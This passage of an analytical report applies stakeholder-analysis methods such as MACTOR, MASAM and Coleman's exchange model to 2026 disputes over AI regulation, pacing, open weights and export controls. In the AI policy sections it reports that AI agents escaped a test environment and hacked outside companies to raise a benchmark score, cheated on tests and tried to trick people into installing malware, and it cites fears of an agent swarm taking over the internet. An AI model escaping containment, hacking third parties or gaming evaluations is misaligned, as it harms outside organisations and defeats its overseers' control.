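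Nine of the eleven groups, including the four most powerful, also support taking beneficiaries' priorities into account when setting objectives. Yet beneficiaries have little influence and depend on others more than any group except the coordinators. Either the supporters do not act on their stated position, or something not included in the table stops them. MACTOR assumes that actors behave in line with their objectives, which Assontia Djoudji lists among the method's limitations.

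The results also illustrate the complaint that MACTOR produces too much output. On the software's map of influence against dependence, opinion makers fall in the "autonomous" area, and Assontia Djoudji treats them as outside the game. Their power coefficient, however, is 0.99, which is almost average. The project management units have more influence than the opinion makers (75 against 61) but score only 0.73 because they are also far more dependent (103 against 36). An analyst could call the opinion makers marginal or fairly powerful, depending on which output they read first. Campaign groups in the AI dispute may have a similar profile, with modest influence and few ties that others can use against them.

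Assontia Djoudji concludes that several parties share in running the system, and that it needs more transparency and a clearer organisation of power. The article attributes nearly the same conclusion to a 2016 study of tourism in Morocco. The conclusion may be true, but it is unlikely to depend on the scores, since it fits both aid projects and tourism.

### Adding bargains to the scores

MACTOR treats positions as fixed, though negotiators often give way on one issue to gain on another. *Multi-issue actor analysis* (Bendahan, Camponovo and Pigneur, 2004), from the University of Lausanne, compares MACTOR with a negotiation model derived from game theory. It identifies flaws in both and combines the two models in a new one, MASAM.

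Camponovo, Bendahan and Pigneur, in *Strategic Analysis of the Environment*, describe the method's four inputs, which experts supply. Position is an actor's preferred outcome on a line between two extremes. Salience is how much the actor loses if the outcome is far from that position. Clout is the actor's share of control over the issue. Influence is the actor's share of control over another actor's decisions. Clout can vary by issue, unlike MACTOR's power coefficient.

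The calculation works like a weighted vote. In an invented example, positions run from 0 (no regulation) to 1 (strict regulation). An operator with 0.6 of the clout wants 0, and a regulator with 0.4 wants 1. If neither influences the other, the expected outcome is 0.4. If the regulator controls 30 per cent of the operator's decision, perhaps because it issues licences, its effective share and the expected outcome both rise to 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58. An actor's dissatisfaction is the gap between its position and the outcome, multiplied by salience, and it indicates who is most likely to go on fighting.

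Camponovo and colleagues illustrate MASAM with public wireless networks in Switzerland, using seven actors and five issues. The actors include mobile operators, internet providers, venues and the regulator, and the issues include free networks and loose regulation. MACTOR would need 77 scores for a case of this size, 35 for positions and 42 for influence. MASAM needs 147 because it also scores salience and clout, which require 35 each. The researchers rely on experts for all of these scores and advise choosing experts who represent the different actors' opinions.

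They address excessive output with better graphics. One chart shows how much each actor's decisions depend on the others, another places actors according to their dissatisfaction with the expected outcome, and a third groups those with similar positions. *Negotiation in Technology Landscapes* (Bendahan, Camponovo and colleagues, 2005) then made the model dynamic, so users can shift an actor's position, let two actors exchange positions, and explore "what if" cases. The charts look easier to read than a dozen matrices. It would take an experiment with real users to establish whether they lead to better decisions, and a comparison with later events to establish whether the expected outcomes are right.

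### Trading control in a Dutch workshop

The American sociologist James Coleman started from exchange itself. In his model, each actor controls a share of several issues and cares about some more than others. It trades control over what it cares little about for control over what it cares about most. An actor's satisfaction is:

U = c₁^x₁ × c₂^x₂ × … 

Here c is the actor's share of control over an issue, and x is its interest in that issue. The actor's interests add up to 1.

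Suppose farmers hold 0.8 of the control over land use and 0.2 over water levels, and a water authority holds the reverse. The farmers' interest is 0.25 in land use and 0.75 in water levels, and the authority's is the reverse. Each starts with a satisfaction of 0.8^0.25 × 0.2^0.75 = 0.28. They trade control one for one until the farmers hold 0.75 of the control over water levels and the authority holds 0.75 of the control over land use. This raises each side's satisfaction to 0.57, and neither can gain from further trade. The model also measures dependence. Before the trade, the farmers' dependence on the authority is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.65, because the authority controls most of what they want.

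Timmermans (2008), in *Interactive Actor Analysis for Rural Water Management in The Netherlands*, tested this model in a one-day workshop for the Dutch Ministry of Agriculture. Timmermans first asked three organisations to name others with an interest in rural water and influence over it, and repeated the question with those they named. Eighteen of the 21 questionnaires came back. To keep the model manageable, Timmermans combined the parties into nine actors, each with one representative at the workshop. The participants listed 74 objectives and grouped them into six issues, including safety, governance, and costs and benefits. Each then compared the issues in pairs, and software turned the answers into scores for interest and control.

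Even this small model has 2,160 possible exchanges between two actors over two issues. Timmermans used it to suggest smaller groups that might have something to trade. One such group was the water authorities, the Ministry of Agriculture and the Rural Credit Bank, which might trade on governance and safety. By the model's estimate, the parties were 31 per cent of the maximum distance from a point where no useful trades remained, compared with 19 to 26 per cent in three earlier applications. Timmermans says the idea behind the smaller groups still needs validation.

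Timmermans calculates an actor's power by multiplying its control over each issue by the issue's value and adding up the results. But applying that rule to the article's control table gives a different ranking from the one in its power table.

| Actor | Power as published | Power calculated from the control table |
|---|---|---|
| Water authorities | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Ministry of Public Works | 0.16 | 0.15 |
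| Spatial planning | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Ministry of Agriculture | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Agricultural Association | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Nature and environment groups | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Automotive and Tourism Association | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Water supply companies | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Rural Credit Bank | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Both columns contain nearly the same nine numbers in a different order. The columns of the control table are also ordered from the largest total to the smallest. Most likely, somebody sorted the columns by size without moving the actors' names. The ministry that commissioned the work comes fourth in one ranking and last in the other.

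The participants seem to have noticed something wrong with the dependence scores they discussed, which came from the control table and put spatial planning first. Some replied that the water authorities were stronger than the model showed, and others thought the planners were weaker because they had no investment budget of their own. Timmermans answered that the model records how the actors perceive one another, so they saw planning as the most powerful actor. Yet the article's abstract names the water authorities first, and both objections agree with the published power table. If the actors' names were mixed up, the workshop also compared the participants' estimates of their own position with the wrong benchmark, and its finding that the ministries tended to underestimate dependence would be unreliable.

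Participants still said that the day had improved their understanding of who depended on whom and had given them a longer view of the policy process, but had not helped them with the substance of rural water management. Several wanted municipal, provincial and national planners to appear as separate actors. Timmermans concedes that much of the learning about roles could have come from an open discussion, though the model seemed to create a good setting for one. The strongest practical argument for a workshop may be that the actors can challenge a wrong score while the analyst is still in the room, though the article does not make this argument.

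### Comparing predictions with events

Few researchers have run different methods on the same dispute and checked the results against what happened. Van der Lei did so for two Dutch cases in *Relating Actor Analysis Methods to Policy Problems* (2009).

In the first case, the authorities were considering flooding part of the Groot Mijdrecht polder, an area of reclaimed land. Van der Lei applied three methods. Conflict analysis works through each party's options to find outcomes that nobody has both the power and the wish to overturn. It suggested that the open-ended new process the inhabitants wanted was not feasible. Transactional analysis, which is built on Coleman's model, pointed to a compromise that combined water storage with respect for the landscape. Q-methodology, which groups people by how they rank a set of statements, revealed deep disagreement about how the authorities had framed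 the problem.

Q-methodology predicted events better in the short term, and transactional analysis was the most accurate over a longer period. These results were interim because no final decision had been made when van der Lei finished. Van der Lei and Herder's *A double analysis of stakeholder interaction in public infrastructure management* (2011) later compared transactional and conflict analysis on the redesign of a Dutch polder's water management and again found transactional analysis more accurate.

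The second case in the 2009 thesis was about whether the Dutch government would force the large power companies to separate from their network businesses. Conflict analysis did better here, indicating that the government had the power to get its way, which it did. Transactional analysis suggested a partial separation because the model assumes that the parties will trade, but they did not.

Van der Lei says two cases cannot establish a general rule, but the pattern makes sense. An exchange model should do better when the parties need one another's cooperation, and worse when one of them can impose a decision. An analyst of AI policy would have to judge which situation applies before choosing a method, and that may be as hard as making the forecast. Neither case included MACTOR, so its predictions remain largely untested. Van der Lei also calls prediction a narrow standard, since a client may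 want an analysis for other reasons, such as preparing a meeting.

### Why good analyses had little effect

In *Exploring the Promise of Actor Analysis for Environmental Policy Analysis* (2008), Hermans, a researcher at Delft, asked whether anyone used the results of actor analyses. Hermans carried out analyses for four water projects between 2000 and 2003. None used MACTOR, but all collected similar information about what the parties wanted and could do. Hermans interviewed representatives of the actors, sent them the interview reports to check, and presented the findings to the project teams. Four to twelve months later, Hermans asked the teams what had changed.

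In each project the analysis produced something the experts considered credible, relevant and new:

- In Egypt, where a team was preparing a national water plan, it showed how far the ministries depended on one another. Earlier consultations had produced little more than a wish list.
- In the Dutch province of North Holland, the experts were working only on diffuse pollution, which has no single source. Decision makers turned out to want a plan that also covered pollution from identifiable points.
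- In Turkey's Büyük Menderes river basin, many actors were worried about boron from geothermal sources.
- In Cebu, in the Philippines, the discussions had left out a private-sector group that controlled part of the problem.

The analyses had modest direct effects. The North Holland team kept its focus on diffuse pollution at first and broadened it more than a year later, probably because of national developments and discussions among decision makers. In Turkey and the Philippines, the interviews and first workshops helped get the parties talking, though any sensible interviews might have done the same. Mostly the teams learned about other people's views or confirmed what they already believed.

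Hermans offers three explanations. First, earlier commitments left little room to change course. The Turkish project had to follow the European Union's water rules, which emphasise water quality and ecology, and lacked the time and money to depart from its brief. Second, experts prefer familiar tools. All four teams relied on engineering methods such as simulation models, and few members knew how to turn a finding about institutions or participation into further work. Third, experts may be advocates without realising it. In the Philippines, the team learned that other actors had different priorities and concluded that those actors needed more education.

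These explanations are plausible, but Hermans presents them as hypotheses, and four cases are too few to distinguish between them. The evaluation relied mainly on the teams' own accounts, cross-checked against project documents, and did not compare the projects with similar ones that had no actor analysis. Hermans measured the effect on the experts advising the decision makers, not on the decisions themselves. A ministry or company that commissions a map of its own rivals might use it more readily than an engineer who receives one as an addition to a technical project.

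The results complicate the trade-off between analytic quality and practical usability that Hermans and Thissen described. *Actor Analysis for Stakeholder Management*, an undated set of slides by Hermans, places model-based methods between theoretical and pragmatic ones, which suggests that they offer a workable compromise. The water projects had a suitable method, a willing team and findings the team trusted, but they still changed little. A simpler calculation would not have given the Turkish team a larger budget or a different brief. Hermans recommends leaving spare time and money in projects to act on the findings, and hiring people with the skills the findings call for, such as facilitators and economists.

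## What the parties said they wanted, up to September 2026

Between June and September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, published essays, open letters and posts saying how they wanted governments to treat their industry.

Two events in July made the argument more urgent. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. One was Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Around the same time, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed about as well as the best American systems.

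Five objectives cover most of what the parties argued about:

- **O1:** mandatory testing of frontier models before release;
- **O2:** tools for a verifiable international slowdown;
- **O3:** freedom to release model weights openly;
- **O4:** rules set through industry-led technical standards;
- **O5:** one US national law in place of state laws.

The table gives the parties' positions as of 28 September 2026. "Leans" means that the position is inferred from a statement on a related question, and "unclear" means that it cannot be determined from the party's statements. CEN and CENELEC are the European standards bodies.

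| | O1 Testing | O2 Slowdown tools | O3 Open weights | O4 Industry standards | O5 One US law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For | For | Split | Split | Split |
| OpenAI | For | For | For | Leans for | Split |
| Google DeepMind | For, voluntary at first | For | For | For | Leans for |
| Meta | Leans against | Leans against | For | Unclear | Unclear |
| Nvidia | Against | Leans against | For | Unclear | Unclear |
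| White House | Split | Unclear | Leans for | Unclear | For |
| European Commission | For, by the developer | Unclear | Split | For, under binding law | Not applicable |
| CEN and CENELEC | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | For | Not applicable |

### Mandatory testing before release

Anthropic made the most detailed proposal. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, its chief executive, Amodei, wrote that disclosure laws had suited a time when nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and that binding rules should now follow. Under his plan, a qualified outside body would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed, but only on those four grounds and with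 safeguards against political favouritism. The tester could be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. In late July Anthropic made clear that the requirement should also cover open-weight models. Amodei added that testing would have to be global to work, so even the Chinese government would need to agree.

OpenAI moved close to this position. Days before Amodei published a second essay in September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements, with common rules for testing and independent assessment (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

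Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis wanted labs to voluntarily share each new model with a standards body up to 30 days before release, and the reviews could later become binding rules, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). His position is hard to score because he supports compulsory testing eventually but might have opposed a proposal to require it in 2026. He and Amodei are on the same side unless the objective includes a date.

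Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark overstated the agreement when he wrote in July, in a remark quoted by Axios, that everyone at the frontier now agreed on third-party testing. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, wanted competitors to have a week or two to test each other's models, because he doubted that officials could judge them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that "we don't need any new laws". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that each company should make sure its own technology is safe and already faces enough legal liability to do so. He was answering a call for a slowdown, so his opposition to compulsory testing is an inference.

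The main argument against testing came from David Sacks, who had been President Trump's AI czar. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Sacks compared a testing agency to the department where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long waits for approval and a handicap against China, and he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means using rules to shut out competitors. Amodei replied that the rules Anthropic supports usually exempt smaller companies or less capable models. This is a good answer for start-ups building on modest models, but a weaker one for a company about to catch up with the leaders, which would lose the exemption just as it became a serious rival. Kahn replied to Sacks that San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000.

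The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to report serious incidents. But the developer is responsible for the evaluation, and no official has to approve the release. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, therefore favours a milder form of testing than Amodei does.

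In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show they comply with the Act. The list of signatories it released on 1 August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Signing is only modest evidence of support for testing, because the Act binds these companies anyway and a signature makes compliance easier to prove. Meta gave up that advantage by refusing, so its choice is probably stronger evidence of what it wanted than its rivals' choices are.

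### Tools for an international slowdown

On 28 July 2026, employees of several rival labs published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because, they said, no company or country could easily slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI development across the whole frontier.

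The list of supporters grew quickly. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy that a GitHub user saved on the first day, lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. Signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety Anca Dragan, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

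thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces an early count by Andrew Trask, in which 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter (546 people), compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI (350) and 1.9 per cent at Google and its DeepMind unit (199). Trask took the employee totals from LinkedIn. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI made its endorsement conditional, saying that the world would need to pace AI at some point in the future if progress became fast enough.

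Campaigners were divided over the statement. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that agreement between bitter rivals was itself a warning. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network stressed that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for years that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the text far too soft. According to thezvi's post, Soares objected that "address emerging risks" could mean a few escaped models to the public and human extinction to the signatories. thezvi agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but thought this was acceptable in order to get so many signatures.

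The Future of Life Institute had already gone further in October 2025, when it published a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 700 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the letter when it appeared. An analyst would have to record the institute as strongly in favour of O2, since a ban also needs verification, although it wants something quite different from what OpenAI endorsed.

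#### Amodei's September essay

In September Amodei went from asking for the option to slow down to asking for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

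Amodei thought that the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. By 2026 they were strong enough, and he believed that even one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
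2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because the law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step matters most for O2. A promise to slow down means little if nobody can check it, and evaluators working inside each lab could check some of it. This step does not help with a country that refuses to let evaluators in.

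Huamani collected the replies. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported pacing, which he said meant slower progress, not a stop. OpenAI also promised to admit embedded evaluators. Hassabis said the details needed work but the direction was correct. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but insisted that a handful of companies should not control it. Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown and said every lab could already move at whatever pace safe training required. Huang thought each company should pace itself until it had something the market would appreciate.

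In their replies, Zuckerberg and Huang opposed a coordinated slowdown, but O2 concerns the tools that would make one possible. Someone could consistently want those tools to exist and hope that nobody uses them, which was roughly the position of many who signed the July statement. The table therefore lists Zuckerberg and Huang as leaning against, and a careful analyst would ask them directly.

Altman added the condition that the government, not any company, should decide when to use pacing tools, which he had discussed with the White House, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Hassabis had suggested in July that his standards body could coordinate a slowdown if its tests uncovered major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). The two men agree on O2 but could still disagree over who would control it.

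### Freedom to release model weights

The signatories of the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, published on 24 July, conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified copies are hard to trace. They argued that prohibition would be the wrong remedy, because defenders against cyberattacks need models as strong as the attackers' and because a few closed models would create single points of failure. They asked Washington to avoid premature restrictions and not to treat distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as theft in itself.

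Two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two labs shared a position that set them against advocates of open models. By 3 August the letter had grown from 25 signatories to more than 270, and the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) included OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceX alongside Nvidia and Meta, but still not Anthropic.

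Amodei explained why on 27 July. He agreed that open weights spread access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, and he said that Anthropic had never advocated banning them. A ban on American businesses using Chinese open models would protect companies like his own, he wrote, but would do nothing about the dangers, since a terrorist is unlikely to be a legitimate American business. He doubted the signatories' empirical claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders. In biology he feared that it favours attackers, who might turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a defence takes years even in the best case. He wanted pre-release tests to answer these questions.

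Anthropic's place on the map therefore depends on how the analyst words the objective. Anthropic agrees with Nvidia and Meta on "no ban on open weights" but disagrees with them on "developers may release open weights without passing a test first". The wording matters for OpenAI and Google too, because they support both the letter and some form of testing, and would have to choose between them if a strong open model failed its test.

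Meta's own position was broader than the letter's. Zuckerberg argued on 28 July that giving everyone access to "personal superintelligence" would prevent a few companies and governments from controlling the future. Sacks took the similar view that frontier AI is too powerful to centralise.

The White House encouraged open-weight models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. A year later, some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese ones. The two positions are compatible if the administration values American open models in particular. The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork, but not those powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which would include any open model at the frontier.

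China's government also argued for openness. Fortune (2026) noted that President Xi Jinping opposed restrictions in much the same language as Huang's letter. MACTOR would count this as a convergence between Beijing and the letter's signatories, although the signatories presented open weights as a way to keep America ahead. The two sides support the same objective for opposite reasons, so a matrix that records only positions would suggest an alliance that neither wants.

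### Rules through industry-led standards

Hassabis's proposal of 14 July for an industry-funded standards body is the clearest statement of this objective. The body would develop benchmarks for dangerous abilities such as cyberattacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026), and Hassabis hoped to launch it by the end of the year. He justified industry funding by saying that the body would need to attract first-rate engineers and pay for large amounts of computing power. He had discussed the idea with the White House, European officials and rival labs, and he described the administration's reaction as very positive. This is the proposer's own account of a private conversation, so it is poor evidence of the White House's position.

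The proposal was popular in the industry. Fortune (2026) listed Nadella, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block and Aaron Levie of the software company Box among its supporters. Altman also praised it, and Clark called it excellent.

Such praise involves little commitment, however, and Anthropic and OpenAI both had plans of their own. Amodei's June essay leaves room for private testers licensed by government, so Anthropic can support an industry body as a tester while opposing it as the final authority. In September, discussing pacing, Nadella objected to control by a handful of companies. The same objection would apply to a standards body funded by the largest labs.

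In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards organisations, to write technical standards for the AI Act. Company experts do much of the drafting, so industry helps write the details of a law that legislators have already made binding. A company that follows a standard accepted by the Commission is presumed to comply with the law. The first standards cover high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. For frontier models, the code of practice serves as a substitute until a standard exists.

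The Commission and Hassabis would both agree that technical standards should play a central part, but only the Commission's version rests on a binding law. CEN and CENELEC favour O4 almost by definition, because they write standards. As neutral organisers of other people's negotiations, they have little reason to take a side on the other objectives.

### One national law in place of state laws

With no federal law on frontier AI, several states passed their own. In his June essay, Amodei credits Anthropic with helping to pass California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which require transparency from developers. In the same years, Anthropic argued for a federal transparency standard. Lehane took a similar position in his September post for OpenAI, calling for mandatory national requirements and saying the company would keep supporting state laws that strengthen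 "the broader AI safety ecosystem".

Both companies say Congress should pass a national law, which is one part of O5. The other part is that this law should cancel the state ones, and their support for state laws suggests they would accept that only in return for something at least as strong. The plans that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had published by mid-July looked more favourable to O5. According to the Axios column, all three wanted the United States to set the terms, not a patchwork of states.

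In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a national framework to override them. Huang's remark that no new laws were needed seems to rule out both the state laws and the national framework.

The legislators who had written the state laws were on the other side. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of what they called the three strongest state laws described recent incidents as a warning shot. AI agents had cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. The sponsors belong on the map as separate actors because O5 would take away their laws.

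### Studies that code positions from documents

Hundreds of laws and dozens of governments are too many to cover by reading essays one at a time. Several research teams have instead turned documents into data, which could in principle fill a position matrix.

MIT's *AI Governance Map* is the largest of these efforts. Researchers took about 1,000 documents from AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies maintained by a research centre at Georgetown University, and had a language model identify each document's proposers (who draft the rule), targets (who must obey it), enforcers (who oversee compliance) and monitors (who track whether it works). The map shows who has formal responsibilities, which would help an analyst list the actors, but it does not record what any of them wants. The collection consists mostly of American documents in English, the majority of them federal. The researchers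 also found that the language model tended to mark a topic as covered when a text merely used the vocabulary of governance.

*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) comes closer to recording national positions. Faveri and Bhasin searched for national AI strategies in 205 countries and territories, found them in 95, and kept those they could read in English. This left 74 national strategies, counting updated versions separately, and three regional ones. They read each document for its goals, approaches and principles, and marked each item 1 if the strategy contained it and 0 if it did not.

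| Element | Strategies containing it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Governments agree most on general language about ethics, which commits them to little, and differ on how to put it into practice. Faveri and Bhasin call this pattern divergence within convergence. Fewer than 30 strategies encourage public consultation, for example. They also found that the Commission gave more weight to diversity and inclusion, while the EU's member states mentioned human rights and national security more often. Mapping the EU as a single actor would hide these differences.

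The coding's main weakness for actor-objective analysis is that it has a 1 and a 0 but no −1. A government that considered public consultation and rejected it gets the same 0 as one that never considered it. The table can therefore show shared support but not open conflict, which is half of what MACTOR calculates.

*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) examines the narrower question of whether the parts of one government's strategy fit together. It covers "15–20" strategies from a database of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and uses matrices and network diagrams to link each strategy's objectives to its methods for anticipating the future and its policy instruments. The most coherent strategies tied economic competitiveness to strong funding for innovation, while ethical objectives often had no matching regulation. The vague sample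 size makes the findings hard to check, but the idea is useful for scoring, since an objective backed by money or law probably deserves a higher strength than one that appears only in a preface.

None of the three studies covers companies' positions on the five objectives, so an analyst still has to read the texts and judge what those positions are.

### Reading motives and silences

The parties' statements are a form of lobbying as well as a source of information. *Identifying stakeholder motivations in normative AI governance* (Heymans and Heyman, 2024) reviews research on how interested parties shape AI guidelines and distinguishes declared interests from hidden agendas. It finds that scholars often allege political motives behind these guidelines but lack a robust method for showing that such motives exist.

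In the summer of 2026 nearly every company's argument matched its commercial interest. Labs that sell access to closed models gain from closer scrutiny of open ones, and Nvidia gains when more organisations run their own models, since they need chips. Either side may still be sincere, but a company would make the same argument out of conviction or self-interest, so the statement alone doesn't show which motive it had.

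Statements are better evidence of what a party wants when the party takes a risk or gives something up to back them. Amodei's offer to let outside evaluators into Anthropic exposes the company to embarrassing reports. OpenAI said in August that it had paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold. The pause makes its support for pacing more credible than an endorsement would, although a company that has just caused an incident has other reasons to pause.

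Companies are also less united than their chief executives' posts suggest. Meta's chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, but Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown in September. Meta's score should follow his statement because he controls the company, but the signatures matter for judging how Meta will behave when its own researchers raise an alarm. Most employees at the other labs did not sign either. By Trask's count, more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's staff did not sign, although the company endorsed the statement. Not signing does not necessarily mean opposition, since some may not have heard of the statement and others may dislike petitions.

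MACTOR scores neutrality as 0, so a hurried analyst will enter the same 0 for an actor that has said nothing. The standards bodies' silence on open weights probably reflects neutrality, but a government negotiating in private may be silent because it cares a great deal. It would be more honest to leave the cell blank and check how much the results change with a +2 or a −2 in it, though the software's whole-number tables do not encourage this.

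Of all the parties, the White House departed most sharply from its stated position. It argued publicly for deregulation and opposed anything like "an FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Yet in the summer of 2026 it restricted frontier models twice. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, after officials concluded that the model had similar capabilities. Nolan describes these interventions as selective, with few rules and little transparency.

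The White House's words and conduct best fit support for government discretion, which is not among the five objectives. Its speeches would give it a negative score on O1 and its actions might give it a positive one, though both scores could be wrong. The administration had shown that it was willing to hold back a model it considered dangerous, but a standing requirement to test every model would also limit its freedom to decide case by case. In late July, according to Axios, it was close to issuing a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced systems, which would keep that freedom.

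## How the parties can put pressure on one another

Public statements can fill much of MACTOR's position matrix but are poor evidence for the influence matrix. Better evidence comes from occasions when one party pressed another and the other gave way or refused. In *The EU AI Act*, Kutscher (2025) sorts the resources parties use into legal competencies, such as the power to investigate, and extra-legal capacities, such as expertise, money and legitimacy.

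Godet's wording for rating the strength of a position can also be used to rate influence, from 1 (affects another actor's day-to-day operations) to 4 (threatens its existence).

### Export orders, requests and contracts in the United States

US export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence for technology that could help a foreign military, and the department can impose this requirement by writing to a single company. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. In August the government agreed to let sales resume in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, but Chinese officials then discouraged their companies from buying the chip. The effect of export controls on Chinese labs is harder to measure. Moonshot released Kimi K3 after years of controls, but it might have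 done so sooner with more chips.

In June 2026 the department sent the same kind of letter to Anthropic, which gives its account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the department required a licence before any foreign national, including those on Anthropic's staff, could use either one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone.

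Anthropic complied but disputed the reason. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. The department exempted some trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the resulting situation between the company and the administration a fragile truce.

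By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It also promised government testers early access to its models, technical staff and computing power. Some of this extended existing cooperation, so it is uncertain how much Anthropic conceded because of the order.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. Three of the department's advisory opinions had also held that using software remotely is not an export. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the order took effect immediately, while a court case would take time.

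The government got OpenAI to limit a release without issuing an order. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. OpenAI began with about 20 companies. It said such a process should not become the long-term default but accepted the limits as the best path to a wider release, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. After further government tests, OpenAI scheduled the public launch for 9 July.

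A White House official then denied that the government had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026), citing an executive order of 2 June that bars compulsory licensing of AI models. The official may be right about the law, but OpenAI received the request while Anthropic's models were still restricted, and it probably thought refusing was risky.

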